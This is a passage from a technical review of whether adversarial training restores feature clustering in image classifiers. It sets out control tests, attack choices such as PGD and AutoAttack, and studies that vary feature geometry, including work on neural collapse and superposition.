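The two models did differ in gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at successive steps. At the first step it averaged 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The model that withstands the larger attack therefore has less steady gradients, which is evidence against treating a smooth attack path as a sign of robustness. Two models are too few to establish whether low alignment predicts anything.

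Durgule finds that the number of steps before the first wrong prediction separates the models best. It clearly separates both robust models from the one trained on clean images, which usually fails at the first step. It can't add much to the comparison between the two robust models at this budget, because their accuracies imply that roughly 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images should still be classified correctly after the last step.

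### The tests and the false readings they exclude

Each test in the table rules out a different way of mistaking superficial clustering for restored structure.

| Test | False reading it excludes | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure distances in the full feature space | The mapping method created the clusters, as t-SNE can | Su and colleagues; Ismalej and colleagues, in their appendix |
| Use test images | The network has merely memorised where to put its training images | Su and colleagues, who found no simplex under attack |
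| Group by true label and compare with clean class means | Features have leaped into neat but wrong clusters | Su and colleagues |
| Add random noise of matching size | Any change of that size would have the same effect | Su and colleagues |
| Use unseen attacks and attacks designed for the defence | The attack failed, so the features never moved | Croce and Hein, for accuracy |
| Follow features through the layers | Features that never left their clusters count as restored | Su and colleagues, for class averages and spread |
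| Change the geometry and hold other factors fixed | Clusters that accompany robustness count as its cause | *CÆNL*, for clean features |

Researchers have therefore run most of these tests on at least one set of networks. On training images, Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks pass the tests on distances, true labels and noise.

Matching perturbation size matters when comparing defences as well as when comparing attacks with noise. Ismalej and colleagues used attacks that differed fourfold in length at seemingly equivalent budgets, and they suggest matching the applied perturbations instead of the budgets. Noise of equal length is also a fairly weak control, because it differs from an attack in its pattern as well as its direction. A stricter control would add the perturbation made for one image to another image of the same class. If that moved features just as far, the movement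 would not depend on fitting the perturbation to the individual image.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to adapt attacks to the defence, use several different kinds and check that each has converged. One reason to include an attack that needs no gradients is that hidden gradients can't stop it, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes. The choice of attack can affect whether an improvement appears. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two training set-ups improved robustness under one-step attacks and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

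A strong attack can also hide differences between networks. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without robust training below 10% accuracy, where small gains are hard to see. Testing at several attack budgets helps, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* uses 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

Testing claims about feature positions also requires an attack that pushes features as far as possible from their class mean. PGD is designed to change the prediction, so a network may keep its clusters under PGD and lose them under this attack. Su and colleagues measured features only under attacks on the network's predictions. If the clusters themselves are stable, they should also survive an attack on the features.

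Measuring features in intermediate layers can show whether a robustly trained network restores displaced features or prevents the displacement. If it restores them, the distance between an image's clean and attacked features, relative to the spread in each layer, should grow in the early layers and shrink later. If training prevents the displacement, this distance should stay small throughout. Su and colleagues tracked class averages and spread by layer but not this distance for individual images, and Ismalej and colleagues measured it only in the last hidden layer.

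### Changing the geometry on purpose

Clusters and robustness can appear together without one causing the other. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), the paper that named neural collapse, reports that the class means tend to form a simplex while adversarial robustness improves, but both could result from longer training.

*CÆNL* comes closer to testing the geometry itself. It penalizes the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, without adversarial training. The networks were ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes, in rounds that each added newly labelled images. With the penalty, the ratio of the two spreads fell from about 4.0 to 1.6, and clean accuracy rose from 71.5% to 73.4%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, every network, with or without the penalty, classified at most one of 5,000 images correctly.

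In that comparison, the networks helped choose which images received labels, so the penalty could also have changed the training data. In a second pair of conditions, with images chosen at random, the ratio fell from 4.0 to 2.9 and robust accuracy again stayed near zero. This is good evidence that moderately tighter clean clusters don't make a network robust at this budget. It doesn't rule out a small benefit at lower budgets, and even the tighter clusters were wider than the gaps between them by this measure.

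Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, manipulated a different aspect of geometry, the overlap between the directions a network uses for different concepts. Their toy networks compressed 100 input values into 20 hidden units and reconstructed them. When fewer inputs are active at once, such a network represents more concepts and their directions overlap more. Gorton and Lewis varied the share of active inputs from 100% to 10% and found that vulnerability mostly rose with the overlap. It dipped where pairs of concepts took opposite directions, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as the amount of overlap.

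They then reversed the experiment. Adversarial training reduced the number of concepts per hidden unit, even with the same share of active inputs. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between concepts was twice as high without adversarial training. Causation ran both ways, so a correlation between geometry and robustness in studies of larger networks could come from either direction.

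The first experiment has a confounder, because changing the share of active inputs also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust, not less. The experiment measures vulnerability as error in reconstructing the inputs under a one-step attack, not as misclassification. In a real ResNet18, they could vary only the robustness, because no method exists for controlling the overlap in such a network.

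Clustering terms offer more control, but published defences often change several things at once. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* attributes a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy to aligning attacked features with clean class prototypes. It also uses a two-branch training scheme, so comparing it with other defences doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. The triplet loss of Mao and colleagues is a cleaner case, but it may have worked by making features less sensitive to pixel changes rather than by tightening clusters.

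Comparing two sets of adversarially trained networks with the same architecture, data, budget and number of epochs could test whether tight clusters themselves improve robustness. The first set would vary only the strength of a clustering term. The second would have no clustering term and would instead penalise how far an attack moves each feature vector relative to the distance between class means. If both sets reached the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack but the second had looser clusters, tight clusters would not be the cause. If the first set had higher robust accuracy even where attacks moved features equally far in both, clustering would have an effect of its own.
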